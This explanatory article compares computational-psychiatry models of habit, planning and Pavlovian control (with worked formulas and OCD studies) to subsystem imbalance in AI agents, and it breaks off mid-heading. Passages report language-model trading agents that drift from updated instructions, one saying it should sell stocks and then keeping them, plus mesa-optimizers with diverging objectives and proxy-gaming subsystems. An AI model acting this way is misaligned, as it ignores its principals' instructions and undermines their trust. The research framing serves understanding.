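# Subsystem imbalance in trained AI agents: what computational psychiatry can and cannot explain

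## What is subsystem imbalance, and why look to psychiatry for it?

Subsystem imbalance is a fault in how the parts of a single agent share control of its behaviour. An agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions, such as a person, a rat or a share-trading program. A subsystem is a part of an agent that computes its own value, goal or action tendency, and that an experimenter can alter separately from the rest. Computational psychiatry, which builds mathematical models of mental illness, describes some disorders as imbalances of this kind, in which one way of choosing has too much influence on behaviour and another too little. Some AI researchers worry about a similar fault in artificial agents. If the two faults really are alike, the psychiatric models should yield predictions about trained agents that an experiment could prove wrong.

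Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), an illness of intrusive thoughts and repeated acts, provides a human example. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* describes a man called John who needs an hour to leave the house in the morning. He checks that he has turned off the cooker and locked the windows. He checks the gas fire five times, and if it doesn't feel right he does the whole thing again, even though he says, "It's ridiculous I know."

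John's opinion of his checking seems to have little effect on whether he checks. Vaghi and colleagues (2017), in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, found a similar split in the laboratory. They gave patients and healthy controls a prediction task in which the environment changed without warning. Like the controls, the patients adjusted their confidence correctly, but they mostly didn't use what they had learned when they acted. The split is less clear outside that task, because John also says he is never sure about the appliances. In the image-checking experiment of *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, 31 patients were about as accurate as 29 healthy volunteers (82% against 80%) and had a checking rate almost twice as high (48 against 26), yet they were slightly less confident in their answers. The picture of a person who is certain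 the door is locked and checks it anyway is therefore too simple, since many patients have good evidence but get less reassurance from it than they should.

In the machine case, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put language models in charge of a simulated share portfolio whose final goal was profit. The models first had to minimise the portfolio's carbon emissions until the total fell below a set threshold. They were then to ignore emissions and move the whole budget, including money in old holdings, into the most profitable stocks. In one run, the emissions phase lasted 32 steps. At step 35, the model Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now the sole objective, that the environment was not its responsibility, and that two poorly performing low-emission stocks were "prime candidates for sale". It kept them anyway, saying it had no explicit order to sell. An older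 model, GPT-4o-mini, missed the change altogether and went on buying low-emission stocks. Most of the newer models did switch, so this failure happens sometimes but is not normal for such agents.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*), who built the simulation, use "intrinsification" for the worst version of the problem, in which an AI system adopts a means as a permanent end. Their agents drifted further from the final goal after longer interim phases, and more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying wrong ones. But this drift may not require an adopted goal. When the experimenters replaced an agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, performance got worse as the strings accumulated, which suggests that the models partly copy their own earlier behavior. Arike and colleagues treat this explanation as only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind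 it were not statistically significant. If it is right, the agent that keeps its green stocks has something closer to a habit than to a second goal.

### Reward, value and three kinds of control

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from the results of its own actions. After each step, the agent receives a reward, which is a number that scores the immediate result. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, and discounting makes later rewards count for less in that total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, a reward of 10 three steps away is now worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

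Agents can learn values from prediction errors, the gaps between what they expected and what they got. Adams, Huys and Roiser (2015), in *Computational Psychiatry*, give the standard formula, which with the discount factor written in is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the stored value of the present situation, r the reward just received and V(s′) the stored value of the situation that follows. The agent then adds a fraction ε of the error to the old value. Suppose a rat expects 4 units of reward from a junction in a maze, turns left, gets 1 unit at once and arrives at a spot worth 5. With γ at 1 the error is 1 + 5 − 4 = 2, and with ε at 0.1 the value of the junction rises from 4 to 4.2. Over many visits the value of the food spreads backwards along the route, although the rat has learned nothing about how the maze fits together.

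That last point separates two kinds of control. In goal-directed control, which modellers also call model-based, an agent chooses by predicting an action's outcome and what that outcome is worth now. In habitual, or model-free, control, it chooses by a stored value or a cue-response link learned from past reward. Adams and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rat that has learned to find salty food in a maze. A goal-directed rat knows the layout and that the food is salty, while a habitual rat has only learned that a certain series of left and right turns is good. If the usual path is blocked or the rat is thirsty, the habitual rat's knowledge is useless.

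The thirsty rat is an informal case of outcome devaluation, the standard test for telling the two apart. The experimenter trains an action, makes the reward worthless (by feeding the animal to excess, for example) and then watches whether the action stops. The experimenter gives no food during the test, because a few disappointing mouthfuls would lower the action's stored value and weaken even a habit. An animal that keeps performing the action is usually taken to be acting from habit. The test does not show what kind of habit it is, because the action would continue whether the animal had a model-free learner, which stores a number for how good an action has been, or a pure cue-response link, which stores no value.

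Pavlovian control consists of built-in tendencies to approach whatever predicts reward and to withdraw or freeze before whatever predicts harm. In a 1986 experiment, a cup of food moved away at twice a chick's speed whenever the chick walked towards it, and came closer whenever the chick walked away. Chicks could get the food only by walking away from it, so their automatic tendency to approach food, which normally helps them, worked against them.

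All these systems can operate in one animal at once. Arbitration is the process that determines how much each influences the animal's action. Many models express it as a single weight, w, between 0 and 1, that represents the goal-directed system's share of control.

### What computational psychiatry models

Comparing a brain with a computer program can cause confusion about what is supposed to be alike. Most of the field uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of describing an information-processing system. Kurth-Nelson, O'Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Approaches for Studying Mechanisms of Psychiatric Disorders*, explain the levels with the example of sorting a list of numbers. The computational level specifies the job, which is to put the numbers in descending order. (They remark that "problem level" would be a better name.) The algorithmic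 level specifies a method, such as repeatedly picking out the largest remaining number or swapping neighbours that are out of order. The implementational level covers the physical details, such as where in memory the list is stored.

Reward learning divides up in the same way. The problem is to get as much reward as possible over time. One method is the actor-critic algorithm, in which an actor picks actions and a critic predicts values. Errors in the critic's predictions train the actor. Researchers have linked the critic to dopamine neurons and the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, and the actor to the neighboring dorsal striatum. An artificial agent can use the same algorithm without containing anything like a striatum, so any useful likeness between a patient and a program must lie at the upper two levels.

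Computational psychiatry works largely at those levels. It models the computations a brain performs and asks how symptoms arise from changes in them. Part of the motive is dissatisfaction with diagnostic manuals, which define disorders by their symptoms. Adams and colleagues complain that two clinicians can therefore agree on a label without any confidence that it corresponds to a single biological or psychological condition.

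*Computational psychiatry*, a workshop report by the US National Institute of Mental Health, distinguishes two branches of the field. Data-driven work applies statistics and machine learning to large data sets to sort patients into groups or predict who will respond to a treatment. Theory-driven work starts from a formal model of how the brain produces behaviour, derives a hypothesis about mechanism from it, and tests that hypothesis. Researchers can usually run a theory-driven model on the same task a patient did and compare its choices with the patient's.

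Only the theory-driven branch has much to offer the study of AI. A classifier trained to detect depression in medical records implies nothing about a trading agent, but a model of two controllers competing for one action is mathematical, so we can at least check whether a given program satisfies it. In *Advances in the computational understanding of mental illness*, Huys, Browning and colleagues (2020) argue that computational errors can produce illness even when nothing else is wrong with the nervous system. They also warn that an imbalance is not a fault in itself. Learning unequally from good and bad results may lead to pathological gambling or to tenacity in the face of setbacks, depending on the person's goals and how often their environment rewards them. Anyone who calls a system imbalanced therefore has to specify the standard they are using.

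### Agents made of parts

AI theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI risk, reached the problem from another direction. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what changes when an agent is a physical thing inside the world it acts on. One consequence is that the agent has parts, which may work against each other. They call the task of preventing this conflict "subsystem alignment".

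Demski and Garrabrant's first illustration is a deliberately crude design with two subsystems. The epistemic subsystem aims only to get the facts right. The instrumental subsystem pursues results in the world and judges its progress by the epistemic subsystem's beliefs. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, the easiest way for it to do well by those beliefs may be to corrupt them. In the discussion under the online version, *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), Garrabrant described how an overly strong epistemic subsystem could also cause trouble. It could accept a little inaccuracy now in exchange for more control, then use that control to make the world easier to predict by destroying whatever is surprising.

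*Embedded Agency* concludes from this that a design should not depend on its subsystems being about equally powerful, a requirement it calls robustness to relative scale. Its real example is the generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other is trained to distinguish them from genuine data. If either gets too far ahead, the training signal disappears and learning can fail. This is the closest idea in the paper to the psychiatric one, because the fault lies in the relative strength of the two parts, and either might work fine with a better-matched partner.

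Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why an agent's parts might have different goals, and the first two are hard to avoid in any large task. An agent has to break its work into subgoals, and a component whose only goal is to build stairs may build them without regard for the rest of the house. The obvious fix is to make each subgoal point back to the main goal. But the component must be simpler than the whole agent, so it cannot hold the entire goal, and the wider system has to judge it by a proxy. It is then hard to reward doing the job without also rewarding the appearance of having done it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a bad guide once something optimises for it.

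Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the same discussion that an agent need not pursue its subgoals so relentlessly. When he writes a post, he tries to make it good without thinking about his larger purposes, yet he does not recheck every word, perhaps because the subgoal comes with a time limit or permits only ordinary methods. That seems right for subgoals an agent sets on purpose, and Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that parts that humans design or an AI explicitly creates may be manageable.

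Their third reason, search, is harder to answer this way because nobody sets the limits. Machine learning searches an enormous space of possible programs, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to score highly on some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the outer process the base optimizer and the optimizer it finds a mesa-optimizer, "mesa" being the opposite of "meta". The inner objective only has to be useful for the outer one during training, so a base optimizer that selects for making pizza may find a mesa-optimizer whose objective is kneading dough.

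*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained in an environment called *Keys and Chests*. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, not for collecting the keys it needed to open them. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the ratio was reversed in testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. This behaviour doesn't show whether the network contains anything that should be called an optimizer or just a learned attraction to key-shaped objects.

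Demski and Garrabrant write that treating the epistemic and instrumental subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is "not particularly realistic", and Garrabrant said in the discussion that he thought a trained system was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction. This is a good reason to look at psychiatry, whose models describe conflicting subsystems without assuming that any of them is clever. Habits, for example, don't plan or deceive, but they can still take over behaviour that planning would handle better.

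### From intractable choice to machine disorders

*Computational Psychiatry for Computers* (Schulz and Dayan, 2020) argues that such models should apply to computers. It starts with an ideal agent, which would infer the state of the world from its prior beliefs and observations, predict the long-run benefit of each available action, and take the best one. This procedure is easy to specify but infeasible to compute in any realistically complex world. Tracking every uncertainty is often intractable even for the present, and predicting the future adds more.

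Any agent that has to act in such a world must therefore take shortcuts, and different shortcuts fail in different situations. Model-free values are available instantly but change slowly when the world does, while model-based prediction adapts at once but takes time and a lot of working memory. Schulz and Dayan conclude that a well-built agent should have both, whether it evolved or was engineered, and that an artificial agent that uses one where it needs the other can suffer the same problems as a person. This argument doesn't depend on neurons, because the difficulty comes from the task and applies to any agent that faces it.

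They sort the resulting failures into three faults, following *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2015). An agent solves the wrong problem when its objective leads to harm even when pursued flawlessly. Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that turns the Earth into paperclips is the familiar example, and Schulz and Dayan suggest that some anxiety works similarly, as a competent solution to the problem of never letting anything terrible happen. An agent is in the wrong environment when evolution, design or learning has fitted it to conditions that no longer hold. The chicks are one example. Another is a child who reasonably learned not to wait for promised rewards in an unreliable home, and who never waits long enough elsewhere to discover that other people keep their promises. An agent reaches the wrong solution when the problem and environment are right but its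 method of choosing fails, as when a model-free learner repeats an action that is no longer rewarded.

One symptom can fit all three categories. John says that if something awful happened he would be to blame. If he dreads blame enough, he might be right, given that dread, to check five times, and he would be solving the wrong problem. If he had grown up in a house with a faulty gas fire, the cause could be the wrong environment. If he judges the risk correctly but goes back to the tap anyway, he has reached the wrong solution. This last reading is the clearest case of subsystem imbalance, but the categories don't match it neatly, because in the chicks, too, one system overrules what another could learn.

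The argument implies that an agent ought to have several systems, but not that training gives it several. A network might well handle the same difficulty with one mechanism that nobody can divide. Schulz and Dayan also grant that machines escape our severe limits on speed and memory, which weakens the pressure towards habits that need little computation. The argument does establish that the failures are possible in principle for any agent with limited resources, and it points to an intervention. Schulz and Dayan treat the balance between model-based and model-free reasoning as a parameter that one could simply reset, whereas they call editing the millions of individual weights of a neural network by hand "a fool's errand".

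An earlier and looser proposal, *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy, 2018), suggested treating harmful AI behaviour as psychological disorder, with a catalogue of machine diagnoses modelled on the psychiatric manual. An agent that tampers with its own reward signal would count as addicted or deluded, and one with a history of extreme punishment might develop depression or post-traumatic stress. The proposed treatments were retraining in controlled settings and artificial changes to the reward signal, as a counterpart to medication. The paper called for formal models but supplied none. It also started from the names of human illnesses, which computational psychiatrists distrust as categories, and calling an agent addicted predicts very little until someone identifies which computation has gone wrong.

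### Dominance and internal conflict

"Imbalance" covers two different claims that need different tests. One is dominance, which means that one subsystem controls behaviour in situations where the agent would do better, by a stated standard, if another subsystem did. For the trading agents, the standard is the written instruction to maximise profit after the switch. If dominance is the right description, weakening the part that favours low-emission stocks should improve the agent's trading after the switch and leave its other abilities largely unchanged.

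Internal conflict means that two subsystems favour incompatible actions at the same time, and that this measurably affects behaviour, for example by causing delay, wavering or extra errors. Silencing either subsystem, even the one that favours the correct action, should therefore reduce these effects.

Dominance and conflict can each occur without the other. GPT-4o-mini kept buying green stocks and mentioned growth only as a further merit of them. It showed little sign of a second pull, so it is at most a candidate for dominance. An agent that always chooses the right action, but takes longer when an old habit favors a different one, has conflict without dominance. Qwen3-235B named the stocks to sell but kept them. It seems to have both, but only if the process that produced the sentence about selling had some influence on the trade, which it may not have had.

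Both hypotheses also assume separability, meaning that one can identify a subsystem and silence or strengthen it while the others keep working. If an agent has no such parts, saying that one part dominates is only a metaphor.

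## How do formal models let several systems share control of one action?

In a formal model, the parts of an agent are terms in an equation, so a modeller can remove one part's influence by setting its weight to zero. For example, suppose a rat can press lever A for food, which is worth 1 to it, or lever B for water, which is worth 0.4. After long training, the experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat and offers it both levers again.

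### One lever, two values

A model-free system stores a value for each action and corrects it after each result:

Q_MF(a) ← Q_MF(a) + α × (r − Q_MF(a))

Here Q_MF(a) is the stored value of action a, and α is the learning rate, written as ε in the earlier update rule. The prediction error in brackets is shorter here because nothing follows the food. With α at 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of lever A from 0 to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.19, and after fifty pellets it is above 0.99. Devaluation happens away from the lever, so it does not change this value. The rat would have to press A and collect the worthless food nine times before the stored value fell below lever B's 0.4.

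A model-based system works the value out afresh each time:

Q_MB(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

P(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, U(o) is the current worth of that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes of the action. Lever A always brings food, so its value was 1 × 1 = 1 before devaluation and is 1 × 0 = 0 afterwards. If one press in five had brought water instead, the new value would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. When an action leads to a further choice, U(o) is the value of the best option there, and the system has to repeat the calculation for every later step, which is why planning takes so much computation.

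The simplest way to combine the two systems is a weighted average:

Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

Lever A now has a mixed value of w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1, which is 1 − w. Both systems value lever B at 0.4, so its mixed value is 0.4 whatever w is. The rat therefore prefers A whenever w is below 0.6. Even at a w of 0.55, when the goal-directed system has the larger weight, the rat prefers the lever that brings nothing it wants. The threshold also depends on the value of lever B. If the water were worth 0.8, the rat would switch to B as soon as w passed 0.2. Because w is the goal-directed system's share of influence over values, it can't be read directly as a share of behaviour.

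Animals and people don't pick the better option every time, so most models add a softmax rule, which turns values into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum in the denominator covers every available action b. The inverse temperature, β, sets how strictly choice follows value. When β is 0, the rat presses at random, and when it is very high, the rat almost always presses the lever with the higher value. With β at 5 and w at 0.3, lever A is worth 0.7 and the other lever 0.4, and the rat presses A about 82% of the time. With w at 0.8, they are worth 0.2 and 0.4, and the rat presses A about 27% of the time. A rat with no habits (w = 1) would still press A about 12% of the time, so a few presses of the useless lever are not evidence of habit.

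These formulas can describe dominance, but the choices they predict don't show whether the systems conflict. At w = 0.6 the rat presses each lever half the time because one system favours A and the other favours B. A second rat, whose systems both value each lever at 0.4, would also press each lever half the time. Telling the two rats apart requires another measure, such as how long each hesitates, which neither the average nor the softmax rule predicts.

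### Letting the surer system act

The average also leaves open where w comes from. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that each system estimates how uncertain its own values are, and that the surer one supplies the value for the action:

Q(a) = Q_MB(a) if σ²_MB(a) < σ²_MF(a), and Q_MF(a) otherwise

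Here σ² is the variance of a system's estimate, so a larger σ² means a wider range of plausible true values. It measures ignorance, not risk. A system can be certain that a lever pays exactly half the time even though nobody can predict the next press. Under this rule, w is always 1 or 0 for a given action. Daw, Niv and Dayan note that a softer version could weight each system by its certainty. One such formula is w = σ²_MF / (σ²_MB + σ²_MF), which gives a w of 0.75 if the variances are 0.01 for the model-based estimate and 0.03 for the stored one.

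The theory's predictions follow from the two systems' different sources of uncertainty. A model-based system makes good use of scarce data because one new fact about the task immediately changes the value of every action that depends on it. In a system that relies on stored values, the effect of that fact spreads back only one step at a time. But planning is error-prone because a real brain can follow only some of the possible paths. In the model, each step of the search adds noise, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. The model also assumes that the task may change at any time, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and neither system ever becomes completely certain.

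In the simulations, both systems started with equally uncertain estimates, but early in training the model-based system's estimates were more certain. After long training, the habit system's estimates became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, and habit took control of that action. The model-based system's estimates remained more certain for the last action before the food, putting the head into the food tray, because evaluating that action takes one less step of search. They also remained more certain when two actions led to two different foods, because the same amount of experience was then spread over more possibilities.

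Rats show much the same pattern. After moderate training with one lever and one food, they stop pressing the lever when the food loses its value, but after extensive training they keep pressing. With two actions and two foods, they still stop, however long the training. The evidence on tray entries is weaker, because the difference in the experiment that Daw, Niv and Dayan used was significant only after they pooled three groups of rats. They also built the model with these results in view, so the match is a weak test of it. Its new predictions are a better test. A demanding second task should push an animal towards habit, and unexpected changes in the rules should push it back towards planning.

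By this theory, our rat with two levers should keep planning. If it has a low w anyway, something has gone wrong. The same low w would be normal, and even sensible, in a rat with one lever and months of practice, because Daw, Niv and Dayan treat both systems as pursuing the same reward by different methods. They contrast this with the popular picture of irrational impulses interfering with a rational planner.

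Rats also provide unusually good evidence that the two systems are separable. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum keeps rats sensitive to devaluation even after heavy training, while damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, makes them insensitive after only moderate training. Temporarily shutting down a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, restored goal-directed pressing in overtrained rats. These rats must have kept the ability to plan while habit controlled what they did, which is close to a clear case of one system overriding another.

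Fully estimating one's own uncertainty takes a lot of computation, so later modellers have looked for simpler substitutes. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* compared several in monkeys that could learn about either objects or actions. One was the size of the prediction error, and another was the difference between the values a system assigned to the two options. These substitutes can be wrong. For example, a large difference in values would suggest low uncertainty even if both values were out of date.

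### Estimating w from a person's choices

Devaluation is a one-off test, and measuring w precisely in one person would take many such tests. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, avoided this problem with a task in which the value of every outcome keeps changing. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds of this task, now called the two-step task.

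In each round, the player first chooses between two symbols, left and right. Left leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and right does the reverse. On either screen, the player then chooses between two options that may pay out money. Each option's chance of a payout drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the best choice changes over time.

The two systems differ most clearly when an unlikely transition leads to a win. Suppose the best pink option is worth 0.6 and the best blue one 0.4. A model-based system values left at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54, and right at 0.46. The player goes left, lands on blue, the less likely result, and wins. If that win raises the value of the blue option to 0.7, left is now worth 0.63 and right 0.67, so the model-based system switches to right, which leads to blue more often. A purely model-free learner chooses left again because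 it won after going left.

The players did some of both. On average, a win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as it would a model-free learner, but less so when they had reached the winning screen by an unlikely route. To measure the mix, Daw and colleagues fitted the mixture model to each person's choices and winnings. For a given w, β and learning rate, the model assigns a probability to every choice, and the best estimates are the values that make the whole series of choices most probable. The median w was 0.39, with the middle half of the players between 0.29 and 0.59, and the median β for the first choice was 5.19. With those median values, our rat would press the useless lever about three times in four.

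Estimating w and β separately requires a long series of varied choices, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behavior. A rat that presses A 80% of the time might have a w of 0.32 and a β of 5, or a w of 0.46 and a β of 10. The model also needs a separate term for repeating the last choice, which players did to some extent whether or not they had won. This repetition is habit in the sense of a pure cue-response link. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* raises the possibility that a growing tendency to repeat, which requires only a counter, can look like a more sophisticated system that weighs whether planning is worth the effort.

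Unlike the 2005 theory, this model holds w constant for each person. Daw and colleagues expected the drifting payouts to keep the balance roughly steady, and they found no trend towards habit during the session. In their brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which most researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors, surprisingly reflected both kinds of value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. One explanation they offer is that the systems share information before their values are averaged, and model-based predictions help train a model-free actor. The actor could then follow a planner's recommendations without further planning.

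So a fitted w of 0.39 summarises behaviour and does not prove that a brain contains two separate systems whose outputs are combined at the end. A more entangled mechanism could produce the same number. Interventions provide better evidence. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) shifted people towards model-free choice by disrupting an area on the right side of the frontal lobes. Disrupting the same area on the left impaired planning only in people with poor working memory. The task has since become a standard tool in psychiatry. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) linked low model-based scores to compulsive symptoms. However, the original version of the task gives players little incentive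 to plan.

### The pull of reward and threat

Pavlovian control requires a separate term because it depends on the reward or punishment expected in a situation, regardless of what the action achieves. Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, measured it with four abstract pictures. The right response was to press a button ("go") after two of the pictures and to do nothing ("no-go") after the other two. One picture in each pair offered a chance to win £1, and the other a chance to avoid losing £1. The 47 participants had to learn the rules by trial and error, and the right response brought the better result only 80% of the time.

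They learned about equally well from wins and losses overall, but they were better at pressing to win than at pressing to avoid a loss. For doing nothing it was the other way round. The model that explained this best gives each response a weight, W:

W(go) = Q(go) + b + π × V(s)

W(no-go) = Q(no-go)

The Q values are ordinary learned action values. The constant b is a general readiness to press, V(s) is the average result that has followed picture s whatever the person did, and π is the strength of the Pavlovian influence. The last term raises the weight for pressing when the picture predicts money and lowers it when the picture predicts a loss, because V(s) is then negative.

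Doing nothing to win is the hardest case, because the pull toward pressing grows as the person wins more often. Suppose a person has learned that pressing wins 20% of the time and waiting 80%, with b at 0.3 and π at 0.5. Early on, when V(s) is 0.5, pressing has a weight of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 for waiting. As the person waits more often, they come to expect more money when they see the picture, so V(s) rises. Once it reaches 0.7, the weight for pressing is 0.85, and the person is drawn back to the button. Only 26 of the 47 participants met the researchers' standard for having learned all four pictures.

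The term describes the choices well, but it may not correspond to a separate Pavlovian system. *Action versus valence in decision making*, a later review, reports that the researchers' own experiments found no sign that the two controllers occupy different places in the brain, though other work does point to different circuits. Part of the effect may also come from ordinary learning, if people learn faster from a rewarded press than from a rewarded wait.

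In that model π is fixed. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, suggest that the Pavlovian share instead depends on how much control the agent seems to have over its rewards:

V(s, a) = w_P × V_P(s, a) + (1 − w_P) × V_I(s, a)

V_P is the Pavlovian value and V_I is the instrumental value, which is learned from the results of actions. Dorfman and Gershman call the weight w, but w_P is clearer here because the weight gives the Pavlovian share. It equals the probability, given the evidence so far, that actions make no difference to reward. If they make no difference, an agent that tracks each action separately is only fitting noise, and it does better relying on the simpler Pavlovian predictor.

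The weight shifts towards whichever predictor did better on the last trial. Suppose w_P starts at 0.5. The Pavlovian predictor gives a 50% chance of reward after this cue, and the instrumental predictor gives a 75% chance after this cue and this action. If the reward arrives, the odds that actions make no difference become 50 to 75, and w_P falls to 0.4. If it doesn't, the odds become 50 to 25, and w_P rises to 0.67.

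To test this, Dorfman and Gershman added an extra cue to a go/no-go task. In one condition, pressing at this cue paid off 80% of the time. In the low-control condition, pressing and not pressing each paid off half the time. As predicted, people in the low-control condition were more prone to press at the task's other cues when they should have held back to get a reward. The result held in two online experiments, which analyzed 185 and 129 people, but the effects were small (0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations).

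Later support is mixed. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021) found in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* that a rhythm in frontal brain activity tracks the model's estimate of control. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, however, a loss of control changed the Pavlovian parameter of a fitted model but not the simpler, preregistered measure of behaviour. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* objects that Dorfman and Gershman's weight fluctuates even when true control stays the same. It bases the weight on the uncertainty of outcomes instead.

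### What control costs

None of these rules puts a price on planning, though people behave as if it had one. They avoid mentally demanding tasks and will even give up some reward to do so. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat the use of control as a decision with costs and benefits of its own:

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

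A control signal has an identity, which is the task it supports, and an intensity. In the Stroop task, for example, a person sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the ink colour. Reading the word is automatic, so the person needs a signal for "name the colour" that is strong enough to overcome it. A stronger signal makes the right answer more likely but takes more effort. The best signal has the highest expected value of control, which may mean accepting some mistakes when the reward is small.

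The same calculation can set w for the rat with two levers. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the share of its presses on the water lever from 18% to 73%, which raises its average earnings from 0.07 to 0.29 per press. The extra planning is worthwhile if it costs less than this gain of 0.22 per press. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* similarly applies the theory to habits, treating them as defaults and using control to override them when they would not produce the desired result.

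This is circular because the rat can't know that planning would earn it an extra 0.22 until it has done some planning. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the brain monitors for signs that it needs more control, such as errors, delays and two responses becoming active at once. That would work in the Stroop task, where the word and the ink color compete. It would work less well for a rat with a w close to 0, whose goal-directed system has too little influence to create much competition, so this kind of monitor could miss the most complete cases of dominance.

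*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* treats delay as the drawback of planning. While an animal deliberates, it could be making quick habitual responses that each bring less reward but come more often, so it should plan only when better information is worth the delay. For simplicity, the model assumes that planning gives perfect information, which the paper acknowledges is false in some tasks. The model is a useful rival to the uncertainty theory because they make different predictions about an animal with unlimited time. Such an animal should always plan if delay is the only drawback, as this model assumes, but should still fall back on a well-practised habit if planning is also noisy, as in the uncertainty theory.

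### Telling the faults apart

Each formula has a quantity that can be wrong, and different errors can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a drug in the food has inflated lever A's stored value from 1 to 3, much as Schulz and Dayan describe addictive drugs hijacking the brain's reward signals. After devaluation, a rat with a healthy w of 0.8 gives A a mixed value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and, with β at 5, presses it 73% of the time. A rat with the normal stored value of 1 and a w of 0.4 gives A the same mixed value, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it also presses A 73% of the time.

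Testing both rats on a second pair of levers, with the same payoffs but no drug, would distinguish them. After devaluation, the first rat would press the useless lever 27% of the time, because only one of its values is corrupted, and the second would again press it 73% of the time. There are also two possible explanations for the trading agent that kept its low-emission stocks. It may have attached too much value to those particular stocks, or new instructions may have too little influence on anything it has practised. Testing it with a different interim goal would help to show which explanation is right.

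| Fault | What is wrong | Behaviour it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong w | The goal-directed system has too small or too large a share in every task | Too small: any practised action continues after its outcome loses its worth. Too large: choices adapt quickly but are slow, and poor when planning is long and noisy |
| Corrupted value | One stored value or reward signal is too high or too low, while w is normal | The agent persists with one particular action or reward and passes devaluation tests on others |
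| Wrong uncertainty estimate | One system's values look more reliable than they are | Habit takes over after too little practice, or keeps control after the rules have plainly changed |
| Mispriced cost of control | Planning seems more or less costly than it is | Too costly: the agent falls back on habit but plans when the stakes rise. Too cheap: it deliberates at length over trivial choices |
| Over-strong Pavlovian term | π or w_P is too high | The agent acts when it should wait for a reward, and freezes when it should act to prevent a loss |

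## Is compulsive behaviour weak goal-directed control or excess habit?

Obsessive-compulsive disorder is the standard human example of a w that is too low. John spends an hour each morning checking the gas fire and calls it ridiculous, so what he knows about the fire seems to influence his behaviour less than it should. His goal-directed system may be too weak to stop an ordinary habit, or his habits may be too strong for a normal goal-directed system to stop. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* treats these as two versions of one habit theory and contrasts them with the older cognitive view that compulsions serve a goal, such as avoiding harm. If the older view is right, John checks because he overestimates the danger, and his systems may be well balanced.

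### The disconnected electrode

*Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* (Gillan and Robbins, 2014) reviews a devaluation experiment that tests these ideas. Patients and healthy volunteers learned to avoid electric shocks to their wrists by pressing a pedal with the left or right foot when a warning picture appeared. The experimenters then removed the electrodes from one wrist and showed the pictures again. Both groups kept pressing to protect the wrist that was still connected. The patients also pressed significantly more than the volunteers for the other wrist, which could no longer be shocked.

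Neither the patients' estimates of the chance of a shock nor their skin conductance suggested that lingering fear caused the extra presses. This counts against the cognitive view, although fear of a shock to a wrist with no electrode is much simpler than John's dread of being to blame for a fire. Gillan and Robbins suggest that compulsions may even cause obsessions, since someone who keeps finding himself at the gas tap, for example, may conclude that he must be afraid of gas.

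The timing of the problem seems to favour excess habit. After three trials with each picture, the patients did as well as the volunteers, and they fell behind only after another 30. Other experiments suggest weak goal-directed control. In a task with points instead of shocks, patients kept responding for rewards that had become worthless. They had learned which response went with which picture, but they knew less than the volunteers about which response produced which reward. In another task, people chose between two wheels that displayed the possible winnings and their odds. Nothing was repeated often enough to become a habit, yet the patients relied less on comparing what each choice might lead to.

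### Two rats with the same w

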